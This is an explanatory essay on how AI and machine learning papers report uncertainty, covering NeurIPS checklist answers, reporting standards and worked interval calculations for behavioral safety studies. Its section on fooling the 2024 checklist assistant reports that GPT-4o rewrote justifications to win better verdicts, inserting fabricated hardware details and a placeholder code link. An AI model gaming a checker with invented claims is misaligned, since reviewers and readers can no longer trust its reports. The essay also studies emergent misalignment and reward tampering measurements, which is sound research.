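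There seems to be no published count of NeurIPS answers to the error-bar question since 2021. A count would be easy to make, because recent papers include their checklists and a script could extract the answers to question 7. A random sample of 400 papers would estimate the share of yes answers to within about 5 percentage points. The answers are self-reported, so someone would have to check a portion of them against the papers.

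### Three answers to question 7

*SHARP* (2025), a paper on generating problems for training reasoning models, answers "no" to the checklist question on reporting uncertainty. It explains that its two main tables show performance scores without error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. This answer is honest and specific about the omission but doesn't give a reason for it.

The cost of training would be a reason to skip repeated runs, but not to leave out the error that comes from using a limited number of test questions. GPQA Diamond, one of the tests in those tables, has 198 difficult science questions. For a model that answers 60% of them correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which takes one line to calculate.

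*FACE* (2025), a paper on extracting human-readable concepts from neural networks, answers yes to the checklist question about error bars. It states that all its quantitative results include a mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds, and it names the tables. Readers can therefore tell what the error bars show, what varied between runs and how many runs there were.

*Rollout Cards* (2026) also answers yes, but its authors say they don't report error bars. The paper proposes a standard for reporting research on AI agents. In one part, the authors rescored results released by others, using different reporting rules. They argue that the rescoring involves no randomness, so they give exact denominators and score changes instead.

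An N/A is the easiest answer to test, because a single table of measured results is enough to show that it's wrong.

### How to test a yes

Reviewers may not check a yes at all. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 evaluations and datasets track to "feel free" to use the checklist as a tool. A reader who wants to know whether a yes is justified can check it in four steps:

1. Find the main claim. Copy the number or comparison that the abstract depends on, before looking at any error bars.
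2. Find the error bar for that claim. An interval on some other result doesn't count. If the claim is that one model is safer than another, look for the uncertainty of the difference, or for enough information to calculate it.
3. Identify what varies. Work out from the methods section what the authors repeated or sampled (seeds, test questions, responses to one question) and how many of each there were.
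4. Compare this with the justification. It should name the same source of variation and the same type of error bar, and lead the reader to the right place.

For *FACE*, the first two steps mean checking that the headline result is in one of the tables the authors name. If a caption has only a "±" sign, someone who skips the checklist can't tell that the number is a standard deviation. In the third step, the seeds cover variation from rerunning the method on the same data but not from choosing different data, so a claim that the method works better in general would need more support. A reader can calculate a confidence interval from the standard deviation. With five runs and roughly normal results, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.24 standard deviations to each side.

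*Rollout Cards* is a harder case because the answer depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that a certain rule changes the scores of these particular released runs, there is nothing random to measure, and exact counts seem to be "other appropriate information" under question 7. If it claims that reporting rules change agent scores by about this much in general, the released runs are a sample, and the paper needs an interval that reflects which runs the team happened to have.

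An auditor should record the author's answer in one column and whether the results include error bars, intervals or tests in another. *Rollout Cards* would be a yes in the first column, but its rescoring results would be a no in the second, however reasonable the explanation. An audit that copied the authors' answers would therefore produce a higher reporting rate than one that read the papers, even if every author had answered in good faith.

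### The 2024 trial of an AI checklist assistant

Checking every yes by hand takes time, which a language model might save. NeurIPS tried this in 2024 with authors as the only users, in a trial described by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist before the submission deadline. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the author's answer and justification, the official guidance, and the text of the paper and its appendices. It returned comments and a verdict of either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers never saw the output.

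The assistant worked from text alone, so it could miss error bars that appear only in figures or tables. It also processed only the first 15,000 words of long papers.

The team recruited volunteers through a blog post and received 539 responses to a survey about their expectations. Authors then made 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 papers. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half on 12 or more, so an author can't easily tell which warnings matter.

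Only 63 people answered the survey afterwards. About 70% of them said the assistant was useful (95% interval roughly 58% to 80%), and about 70% planned to change something. They rated its usefulness about 20 points lower than they had expected to. Goldberg and colleagues checked for selection bias by comparing the earlier expectations of people who did and didn't answer the second survey, and found no substantial difference. That check can't detect the most likely bias, which is that people who were disappointed by the assistant skipped the second survey.

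Fifty-two survey responses described problems. Twenty complained of inaccuracy, often because the assistant asked for something already in the paper, and 14 said it was too strict. Five said they had no room for the changes within the page limit. Three noticed that the feedback changed between submissions even though the paper and checklist hadn't.

Authors often planned to revise their completed checklists. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications for checklist answers, and at most two mentioned the discussion of standard errors.

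The resubmissions support the same conclusion. Authors uploaded 40 papers a second time and rewrote at least one justification for 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Authors changed at least one answer for 22 papers, and three authors changed their answer on error bars from no to yes. The analysis compares the two checklists, not the two manuscripts, so those three may have added error bars or only changed their minds about the question.

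Goldberg and colleagues also compared the assistant's verdicts on the first and second submissions:

| What the author changed for that question | Verdict improved | Verdict got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer nor justification | 7% | 12% |
| Justification | 13% | 5% |
| Answer | 15% | 2% |

The first row is a rough measure of noise. The verdict changed in 19% of cases where the author left the checklist entry unchanged, though some of these authors may still have edited the paper. The improvements in the other rows are small by comparison and come from only 40 papers.

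### Fooling the assistant

The team then tested whether someone could get better verdicts without improving the paper. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the checklists from all 234 submissions and told it to rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback. It had three attempts and couldn't change the paper. For each question it kept the version with the best score, and the team resubmitted that version to the assistant several times.

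Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The fresh evaluations matter because the best of three noisy scores would look like an improvement even if the rewriting had achieved nothing. The team read the new justifications and found fabrications that the assistant had accepted, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for code that was supposedly available.

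The published intervals around these scores are probably too narrow. The team evaluated each submission three times and treated the 702 results as independent, but repeated verdicts on the same paper tend to agree. If they always agreed, the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. Wider intervals are unlikely to overturn a result that is in the same direction on 14 questions.

Opritoiu found a similar weakness in another model, which took its evidence from the checklist instead of the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects more broadly that the assistant checks only whether a paper claims to report error bars. Someone who invented their results could easily complete any such form. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

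### Do checklists improve reporting?

A checklist that some authors answer carelessly could still be worthwhile if it reminded others to calculate an interval. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, calls the additions to the NeurIPS question since 2023 "statistics creep", but that doesn't settle whether checklists improve papers. Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the 2019 program affected quality.

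Magnusson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from machine learning. An earlier team had read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, before the language-processing checklist existed, and recorded which of ten checklist items each paper contained. Magnusson and colleagues compared those results with the checklist answers for accepted papers from 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten items, including summary statistics, were more common after the checklist was introduced.

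The main problem with the comparison is that readers checked the 2018 papers, while authors described the later ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 15 of the 50 earlier papers (30%) reported summary statistics and authors said that 45% of the later papers did. If only 71.5% of those claims were true, as with the claims about code at NeurIPS, the real rate would be 32%, and almost all of the apparent improvement would disappear. The small sample adds uncertainty, since the 95% interval for 15 out of 50 runs from 19% to 44%.

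However, the 2018 sample included only papers with experimental results, which should have raised its rates compared with a group that also contained theory papers. Nobody knows whether this makes up for the exaggeration.

Other things also changed between 2018 and 2020. NeurIPS introduced its own checklist in 2019, and many researchers submit to both kinds of conference. The study had no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist, so it can't separate the form's effect from a general trend. Magnusson and colleagues describe their result as evidence of a possible increase, which is about as much as it supports. They also found little change between the four conferences once they excluded items affected by changes to the form, so any initial improvement didn't continue over that year.

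### Evidence from biomedical journals

Biomedical journals have used reporting checklists for longer, and researchers have tested them in better-designed studies. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review which found that CONSORT, a checklist for randomized medical trials, made reporting more complete.

One study compared reporting before and after *Nature* introduced its checklist. This design can show that reporting changed. But like the language-processing comparison, it can't by itself separate the effect of the checklist from other changes over the same period.

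The other, IICARus, was a randomized trial of ARRIVE, a checklist for animal experiments. A general trend toward better reporting should affect both groups equally, so a difference between them too large to be due to chance would be evidence that the checklist had an effect.

Neither study can show directly what a checklist does in machine learning. In animal research, authors can't add some safeguards, such as blinding, after an experiment. A researcher with a behavioral safety study can calculate a standard error from existing responses on the day of the deadline, so a reminder could plausibly work better for standard errors than for blinding. A reminder can't do much for an author who trained one model and has no computing budget left for another.

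A reporting form can also be in use for years without making the practice it covers common. Tobias Straub's *95% of Experimental Life-Science Papers in Three Months of Nature* (2026) is a small audit of the form *Nature* now uses, which requires authors to explain how they chose their sample size. In only 4 of 83 papers, authors claimed to have done a power calculation, which works out in advance the sample size needed to detect an effect of a given size. The 95% interval for that share is about 2% to 12%. Straub found a clear and consistent calculation in only one of the four. The most common explanation, given in 35 papers, was that earlier studies had used the same sample size.

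Straub did the audit alone. It has no data from before the form existed, so it can't show whether the form raised the rate. It does show that making answers public is useful, because Straub's software could collect the explanations automatically. However, the software first labeled nine papers as having a power calculation, and five of those explicitly said they had none.

A randomized trial at a machine learning conference would largely settle whether the checklist changes reporting. The organizers could show the error-bar question to a random half of authors, then have readers who don't know which group a paper is in check whether its main claim has an interval. With about 360 experimental papers in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share that do. Because authors have already seen the question for several years, the trial might understate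 the effect the checklist had when it was new.

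## Proposed reporting standards for behavioral safety studies

The conference questions on error bars don't mention LLM judges, cutoff scores or rare behaviors, and they don't apply to system cards. Several groups have proposed standards that cover some of these gaps. The most detailed one for research papers is a checklist from Gupta and colleagues, whose critique appeared at ICML 2026, for studies that describe a model's failures in human terms.

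### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues want authors to state which of three kinds of evidence each main claim has:

1. Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setup, according to a given evaluator.
2. Functional evidence shows that the behavior consistently causes harm, such as misleading people, across reasonable changes in prompts, users and settings.
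3. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens. It requires an intervention, such as removing a suspected cause and checking whether the behavior changes.

A paper doesn't have to provide these kinds of evidence in order, and which kind is needed depends on the decision. Behavioral evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or disclosing a problem, but functional evidence makes a stronger case for restricting the model's use.

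The interval a paper needs also depends on the kind of claim it makes. For a behavioral claim, an interval around the rate may be enough if the paper limits the claim to its own setup. A functional claim is about consistency, so its interval should include the variation between prompts and between users. For a causal claim, the interval should be for a difference, such as the difference between the misbehavior rates with and without the intervention.

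### What the checklist asks authors to report

The checklist has more than 30 items. These are the ones that bear on uncertainty:

| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Data sizes | The number of training examples, test items and independent trials, including judge samples |
| Scope | Why those numbers are large enough for the claim |
| Repeated responses | Several independent responses to each prompt, and how much they vary |
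| Prompt wording | Results for paraphrases, other formats and, where relevant, negated versions |
| Sampling | How much the result depends on temperature, similar settings and random seeds |
| LLM judge | The model and version, prompt, settings and samples per item, plus agreement with human labels and common errors |
| Decision rule | The threshold, whether a score exactly on it counts, and how scores are combined |
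| Uncertainty | Effect sizes with confidence or bootstrap intervals, and the distribution of outcomes |
| Rare behaviors | The base rate, and a discussion of statistical significance if there are only a few positive cases |

An effect size is the size of a difference, as opposed to whether it is statistically significant.

The item on rare behaviors matters because small studies can easily miss them. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 responses, researchers need about 3,000 independent responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Gupta and colleagues praise Denison and colleagues (2024), who ran more than 10,000 trials to detect rare reward tampering and reported how often it occurred.

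The checklist sets no minimum sample size, which is sensible because the right size depends on the claim. More seriously, it doesn't specify what an interval should cover, and neither does the benchmark checklist by Yu and colleagues. It also recommends repeating each prompt but doesn't state that the simple formula no longer applies when authors do this.

The item on seeds is also unclear. It groups random seeds with temperature, so an author could reasonably vary only the sampling seeds, even for a claim about a training method.

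### How the scoring rule changes the rate

The items on judges and thresholds come from an experiment on emergent misalignment. Gupta and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on harmless but unusual data. One dataset had 5,000 examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the other had 200 factual answers about scatological topics such as manure.

An LLM judge then scored each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. A response counted as misaligned if its coherence was above 50 and its alignment was below 30. The team rescored the same responses with another judge and with slightly different rules. For the model trained on aesthetic preferences, the misalignment rate changed as follows:

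| Judge and type of score | Boundary scores excluded | Boundary scores included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 8.0% | 12.9% |

A boundary score falls exactly on a threshold, such as an alignment score of 30. With GPT-4o mini's most likely scores, including boundary scores more than doubled the rate. Few authors would think to report whether their cutoff was "below 30" or "30 or below", but here that choice changed the rate more than most sampling errors would.

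The weighted average solves this problem. It averages the judge's possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, and the result is rarely a whole number. It doesn't determine which judge to use, and the team couldn't calculate it for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities for that model.

For a model that Kaczér and colleagues had trained on legal data, changing the boundary rule alone moved the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. That is a larger change in percentage points than the widely quoted range of 3.7% to 12.9% from the same experiment.

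Gupta and colleagues recommend using these rates to compare models, not as absolute measures of safety. Their results partly support this. The model trained on aesthetic preferences had a higher rate than the one trained on scatological answers under all five combinations of judge, score and boundary rule, but the gap ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. A shared judge may therefore rank two models correctly without reliably estimating how much they differ, though one pair of models is little evidence for a general rule.

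### Testing the checklist on 54 responses out of 918

The same experiment is a good test of the checklist because the researchers who ran it also proposed the checklist and presumably understood it. They collected 150 responses to each of eight prompts from the model trained on aesthetic preferences. Using weighted averages, the judge rated 918 of these 1,200 responses as coherent and 54 of the coherent ones as misaligned. The paper gives the rate as 5.88% without an interval, although its checklist calls for one.

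The paper gives the counts, so a reader can calculate the missing interval. The simple 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 7.6%. For the model trained on scatological answers, 47 of 1,039 coherent responses (4.5%) were misaligned, with an interval of 3.4% to 6.0%.

These intervals are reasonable for a claim about how each model answers these eight prompts. They are too narrow for a claim about prompts in general, because about 115 coherent responses came from each prompt, and even a small correlation matters with groups this large. With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the approximation used earlier for families of prompts divides the number of responses by:

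1 + (115 − 1) × 0.05 = 6.7

The 918 responses then provide about as much information as 137 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 3% to 11%. Even that may be too narrow, because eight prompts give little evidence of how much prompts differ.

The paper doesn't break the 54 responses down by prompt, so a reader can't estimate the correlation. If 40 of them came from one prompt, the misalignment rate on the other seven would be only about 1.7%. A table listing the count for each of the eight prompts would have provided this breakdown without any new experiments.

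The choice of interval affects one of the paper's comparisons. Gupta and colleagues call their rates comparable to the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues found after training on deliberately misaligned code. That figure is just below the simple interval for the aesthetic model but well inside the wider one. The 4.01% figure also has its own uncertainty, which the comparison leaves out.

The rate also depends on the denominator. It excludes the 282 of 1,200 responses that the judge labeled incoherent. Among all 1,200, 4.5% were misaligned. Excluding incoherent responses is sensible, and the paper reports both rates, so readers can see the effect.

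Even with an interval, readers couldn't tell how much of the 5.88% the training caused, because the results don't include a misalignment rate for the model before this training. The paper also criticizes other studies for telling the judge that the model might be harmful, since this could bias the judge's scores, but the judge's prompt in this experiment contains the same kind of warning.

The paper follows many of the other recommendations. It gives the size of each dataset, the sampling settings, the judge's full prompts and the thresholds, and it tests a second judge. The missing interval doesn't undermine the modest claim that a model trained on harmless data can produce some responses that this judge calls misaligned. It matters more when other studies use 5.88% as a baseline, as the paper suggests.

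### Objections to stricter standards

Some researchers worry that checklists will lengthen appendices without improving the science. A co-author of the original emergent misalignment paper, who managed the project and developed its judge, warns of "performative" science, in which authors add more judges, more prompts and a few hundred hand-scored responses because reviewers expect them, even if nobody suspects a problem.

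This researcher had read about 500 responses that the judge called misaligned and was satisfied that the judge worked well. The paper also tried different thresholds and said the chosen ones were arbitrary. The researcher thought further calibration would have delayed the paper and added almost nothing. Reviewers had asked for human calibration without suggesting how the judge might be going wrong. The researcher accepts that stronger claims, such as that an intervention reduces misalignment by 10%, need a better judge.

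One of the checklist's authors replied that the first paper on a phenomenon doesn't have to be perfect, and that the problem is later papers reusing its questions and judge without examining them and then drawing broad conclusions. The co-author agreed that the team would probably have spent more time on the judge if it had expected so many follow-up studies.

Another researcher described projects in which a slightly different judge prompt changed the misalignment rate by around 10%, and people spent days looking for a bug that didn't exist. The researcher also pointed to a follow-up paper in which most of the misaligned responses from some models came from a single question. More questions would have reduced this risk, which also applies to the eight prompts above.

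The objection is strongest for time-consuming items such as hand-scoring hundreds of responses, which may reveal little if the authors have already read many of them carefully. It is much weaker for intervals, counts per prompt, boundary rules and judge settings, because authors already have this information and can report it in minutes. Reviewers could reasonably insist on these quick items and ask for the time-consuming ones only when the claim depends on them.

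A second objection is that society may have to act on catastrophic risks before the evidence is strong. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that uncertain evidence can justify action, such as monitoring or outside evaluation, but that researchers shouldn't describe that evidence as settled.

Reporting uncertainty can even help the case for precaution. If a study estimates a misbehavior rate of 6% but the true rate could plausibly be 11%, a cautious regulator may want to plan for 11%. A regulator who sees only the 6% estimate can't tell that the rate might be that high.

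Others argue that exploratory research needs looser rules, because strict ones could discourage people from looking for unexpected behavior. Gupta and colleagues agree that such work is valuable and ask only that authors label it exploratory. This is a fair compromise if the label appears in the abstract. A researcher who finds one striking transcript can publish it without a confidence interval, but should avoid implying that the behavior is common.

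### Runs and intervals in company reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how company reports describe tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. These tests measure what a model can do rather than how often it misbehaves, but most of the standard's statistical rules would also suit behavioral studies.

STREAM has 28 criteria. A report can satisfy each one fully for one point, partly for half a point, or not at all. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. These rules concern uncertainty most directly:

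| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | A confidence interval, standard error or similar measure, with the level of any interval | Also the number of runs, with the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labeled graph |
| Test size | The number of items used | If these are only part of a longer test, its full length and how the evaluators chose the items |
| Automated grader | Whether anyone checked it against experts or another grader | A measure of agreement, or an explanation of why nobody checked |
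| Other test conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics, or a reason for not testing variations |
| Human comparison | Summary statistics for the human scores | Also the uncertainty of those scores |

The company's report must itself include all this information, so that readers don't have to piece together one result from several documents. For example, a company can't rely on a benchmark's original paper to supply the human scores.

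The number of runs is particularly useful because STREAM encourages companies to report a model's highest score as well as its average. One dangerous answer may matter even if the model usually fails. But the highest of 50 scores will usually be higher than the highest of five, so readers can't interpret the highest score without knowing how many runs there were.

A report can get full credit for uncertainty and still give an interval too narrow for its conclusion. The standard's sample texts show how. In one, an invented model scores 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A third describes a test with 48 questions.

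Suppose all three described the same test. The interval comes from ten runs on the same questions, so it reflects only how much the model's answers vary from run to run. It is well below 60%, so the model appears to pass. An interval that also accounted for the choice of questions could be as wide as 34% to 61%, which would weaken the evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The standard doesn't require companies to state which of these intervals they are giving. McCaslin and colleagues state that it assesses only the reporting, so a flawed evaluation can earn full marks. That limit is reasonable, but naming the source of variation is part of reporting. Adding this requirement to the uncertainty criterion would take one more sentence.

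The rule on human scores is needed because their uncertainty is easy to overlook. In the sample text, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of about 52% to 72%, twice as wide as the model's. A company that claims its model is worse than experts therefore needs to report the uncertainty in both scores.

### Sample size and multiple comparisons

Neither the checklist for behavioral studies nor STREAM requires a formal sample size calculation or has a rule for correcting for multiple tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers both. It combines recommendations from a review of 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems into a long list of what an evaluation report should contain.

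The proposed standards call for a power analysis or another justification of the sample size, along with the smallest effect the study could detect. Suppose a study collects 100 independent responses from each of two models, and the first deceives in 12% of cases. The second model's true rate would have to be about 27% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

The list also covers how authors dealt with multiple comparisons, flexible choices in the analysis, and optional stopping, which means collecting data until the result looks good. In a safety paper, comparing a few models on several kinds of misbehavior can quickly add up to 20 tests, enough to make a false positive likely. Authors should also state which hypotheses they chose in advance.

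To fill gaps in the standards above, authors should also state which sources of uncertainty they included and which they left out, and explain the assumptions behind their intervals, including whether the results are independent or grouped. Reporting this information would have revealed the problems with the eight prompts and the 48 test questions.

The list is much stricter than the tool that Ghosh and colleagues built from it. The tool gathers published results into a public database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The field for a result's standard error or confidence interval is optional. An entry can also give an interval's endpoints without its confidence level, which wouldn't meet STREAM's minimum.

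The tool also flags cases where organizations' scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5 percentage points, without allowing for chance. On a test with 15 problems, like the AIME set that Recht discussed, one extra correct answer changes the score by 6.7 points, enough to trigger a flag. Of the 181 sets of results from more than one organization, 94 (52%) exceeded the threshold. Some of these gaps probably reflect different test setups, but the flag alone can't show how many are noise.

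Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results in the database lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a response. Some companies may have published these settings in places the tool didn't capture, so the true share could be lower. Without the settings, a reader can't rerun the test to find out how much the score varies. Someone could also use the optional uncertainty field to count how many entries include an interval, though that count might likewise miss intervals published elsewhere.

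### Official guidance and adoption

Ghosh and colleagues cite NIST AI 800-2, an initial public draft of guidance from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dated January 2026. The draft may change, so authors should check for a newer version before relying on it. They can already label their intervals with the terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", which NIST introduced in February 2026.

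Governments' expectations that companies will test their AI models have developed faster than rules for reporting the results. According to McCaslin and colleagues, tests of dangerous capabilities are a key part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and of voluntary commitments to the White House. When they wrote in 2025, no standard for documenting those tests was widely used.

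The three proposals have no means of enforcement, and there is little evidence that others have adopted them. Companies consulted on a draft have not committed to following it, and a checklist published at ICML does not automatically become a conference rule. Ghosh and colleagues, who included STREAM in their comparison of reporting standards and tools, write that most such standards remain proposals.

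| Proposal | Main demands on uncertainty | Who should follow it | Adoption and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist by Gupta and colleagues | Trial counts, repeated responses, judge settings, decision rules, effect sizes with intervals, base rates | Authors of studies on humanlike misbehavior in models | Voluntary; its authors don't want it used as a universal threshold, and left an interval out of one of their own results |
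| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | An uncertainty measure for each score, and the number of runs for full credit | Companies and evaluators reporting chemical and biological tests | Voluntary; outsiders can use it to grade reports, and its authors tried it on several |
| Evaluation Cards, by Ghosh and colleagues | Sources of uncertainty, sample size, multiple comparisons and assumptions; the tool's uncertainty field is optional | Anyone who publishes an AI evaluation | A working public tool that collects existing results; it displays missing information but sets no pass mark |

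## A worked example: reporting one behavioral safety study

The study in this section and all its numbers are invented. Researchers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a small dataset) and want to know how often it deceives afterward. They ask it eight questions, 100 times each, and an LLM judge flags 96 of the 800 answers (12%) as deceptive.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
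|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers out of 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 40 |

The researchers want to put the 12% in their abstract with an interval. They first have to decide what would change if they repeated the study.

### Two intervals for the same 12%

The simple formula for a rate gives a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 800), or 1.15 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 9.7% to 14.3%. The formula treats the 800 answers as independent, which they clearly aren't, since an answer to question 8 is 20 times as likely to be flagged as an answer to question 1.

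The alternative, which Miller recommends, is to average the answers to each question first and treat the eight question rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 12.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 12.6 / √8, or about 4.5 points. With only eight values, the multiplier for a 95% t interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about 1% to 23%.

Miller also gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which starts from the individual answers. With 100 answers per question, an average question would have 12 flags. The formula takes each question's difference from 12, squares it, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of answers:

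√(10² + 8² + 7² + 6² + 4² + 1² + 8² + 28²) / 800 = √1,114 / 800 = 4.2 points

If the answers were independent, the differences would mostly be small. Question 8 has 28 more flags than average and contributes 784 of the 1,114, or 70%. The result is slightly below 4.5 because the formula in effect divides by eight, while the usual standard deviation divides by seven. The choice of divisor hardly matters with hundreds of questions, but with eight it's safer to use the larger figure.

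Clustering affects the standard error more on some tests than others. When Miller applied clustering to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose by 10% on one reading test and by 88% on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. In the invented study, the clustered standard error is 3.6 times the simple one.

Researchers can use the *evalci* library instead of programming any of this themselves. It handles repeated answers to the same question and reads the output of two common evaluation tools directly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a random-effects model, which treats the questions as a sample from a wider pool. Miller's clustered and paired formulas are special cases of this method, which can also compare more than two language models.

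Even unlimited answers to each of the eight questions would reduce the standard error only from 4.5 to about 4.3 points, because almost all of it comes from differences between questions. Spreading the same 800 answers over 80 similar questions, with ten answers each, would have reduced the standard error to about 1.7 points.

### Which claim each interval supports

The narrow interval supports the claim that if the researchers asked this model the same eight questions again, the judge would flag about 10% to 14% of its answers. The simple formula is slightly too cautious for this claim, since combining the sampling error of each question separately gives a standard error of 1.07 points instead of 1.15. A claim about how the model would answer other questions of the same kind needs the wide interval.

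Researchers can't tell from the data which claim to make. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that sampling justifies the adjustment when the population of interest contains clusters that the sample lacks. From a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 groups, they drew 1% of the units at random, so every group was well represented. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was correct because no groups were missing from the sample.

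A company that cares only about the eight fixed questions in its release test can similarly use the narrow interval. A safety paper that concludes "the model is deceptive" needs the wide interval, because that conclusion also applies to questions that were not tested.

The wide interval is only approximate, though. A t interval works best when the mean would be roughly normally distributed across different sets of questions, which is doubtful with eight rates, one of them far above the rest. Without question 8, the mean rate would be 8%, with a t interval of about 2% to 14%, so a researcher who happened not to write that question would get both a lower rate and a narrower interval.

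Bowyer and colleagues also ran their simulations with grouped questions. With few data points, even intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own underlying rate produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from it, but it is a sensible alternative for a study this small. Whichever method the researchers use, they should print all eight rates, which fit on one line and show the skew directly.

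### Three training seeds

So far the researchers have tested one trained model. They now repeat the fine-tuning with two more seeds and ask each new model the same eight questions 100 times. The rates for the three models are 7%, 12% and 17%.

The mean is 12%, the standard deviation is 5 points and the standard error is 2.9 points. With three values the multiplier is 4.3, so the t interval runs from −0.4% to 24.4%. The NeurIPS guidance warns against impossible values like this negative lower bound. Cutting the interval off at zero would remove it, but the estimate would still rest on only three values.

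It's better to list the three rates than the interval, because they take less space and show everything it was calculated from. Random variation from sampling answers doesn't explain the spread, since each rate has a standard error of only about 1 point on these questions. The researchers can conclude that the training seed affects the rate, but they can't estimate precisely by how much.

The 1% to 23% interval leaves out variation between training runs. All three models answered the same eight questions, so the list doesn't show variation between questions. The researchers should also state why they chose the 12% model for the detailed results. "It was the first one we trained" is a good reason. If they give none, a reader may wonder whether they picked it after seeing the rates.

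### A second judge

The researchers give the original 800 answers to a different LLM judge, which flags 72 of them (9%). They should report the 9% as a separate sensitivity result, to show how much the rate depends on the scoring. Averaging the two judges' rates to get 10.5%, or widening the interval to include both, would be a mistake. The two judges aren't a random sample of judges, and the average would describe a rule that neither applied.

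Comparing the judges' intervals would also be misleading, because both judges scored the same answers. The simple interval for 9% runs from about 7% to 11%, which overlaps with 9.7% to 14.3%, so a reader might conclude that there is no difference between the judges. Suppose both flagged 66 of the answers, the first judge alone flagged 30 and the second alone flagged 6. They agree on 95.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.76, but in most of the disagreements only the first judge flagged the answer, so the first judge is probably stricter.

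Someone should start by reading the 36 answers on which the two judges disagree. Reading them would show how the judges' standards differ, but not the mistakes that both judges make.

### The results sentence

A poor version would be:

> The fine-tuned model is deceptive 12% of the time (95% CI 9.7–14.3%).

The sentence is about the model in general, but the interval covers only repeated answers to eight questions. It also leaves out the judge, the number of questions and the other two training runs. A better version takes four sentences:

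> The model gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, and the judge flagged 96 of the 800 answers (12%) as deceptive. If we treat the questions as a sample of similar ones, the 95% t interval is 1% to 23%. This interval is approximate because there are only eight per-question rates and they are skewed, ranging from 2% to 40%. Two models trained with other seeds had rates of 7% and 17% on the same questions. A second judge flagged 9% of the original 800 answers.

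The abstract has less room. It could state that a judge flagged 12% of the model's answers to eight test questions, and that the rate ranged from 2% to 40% across questions and from 7% to 17% across three training seeds. It should describe these as ranges of observed results, not confidence intervals.

Miller suggests that a table of results show the standard error in parentheses below each score and the number of clusters beside the number of questions. In this study, the columns would show 800 answers and eight questions. For a claim about questions in general, the 800 answers provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, so a reader who sees only "n = 800" will greatly overestimate the evidence.

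### The figure caption

The researchers plot the eight question rates. A poor caption would be:

> Deception rate by question. Error bars computed by bootstrap.

Like the Anthropic label that *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes, this caption names a method but not the type of bar. It also doesn't specify what the researchers resampled. A better caption would be:

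> The figure shows the share of answers that the judge flagged as deceptive for each of eight questions, with 100 answers per question from one trained model. The bars show 95% Wilson intervals, which cover only the variation between answers to the same question. The dashed line shows the mean of 12%.

The phrase "one trained model" keeps readers from assuming that the bars include variation between training seeds. The bars for the low rates will be lopsided, which is correct. The interval for question 8 runs from about 31% to 50%, so even its lower end is far above the rates for the first six questions.

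### The checklist justification

A poor answer to the NeurIPS question on error bars would be:

> Yes. We include error bars where appropriate.

A reviewer can't check this, because it doesn't identify a result, a method or a place in the paper. A better answer would be:

> Yes. Section 4.1 gives a 95% t interval for the main rate, calculated from the eight question rates. It accounts for variation in the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. It assumes that the questions are independent and that their mean rate is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with eight skewed rates. Section 4.2 lists the rates for three training seeds, and Section 4.3 gives the result from a second judge. The bars in Figure 2 are 95% Wilson intervals and account only for variation in the sampling of answers.

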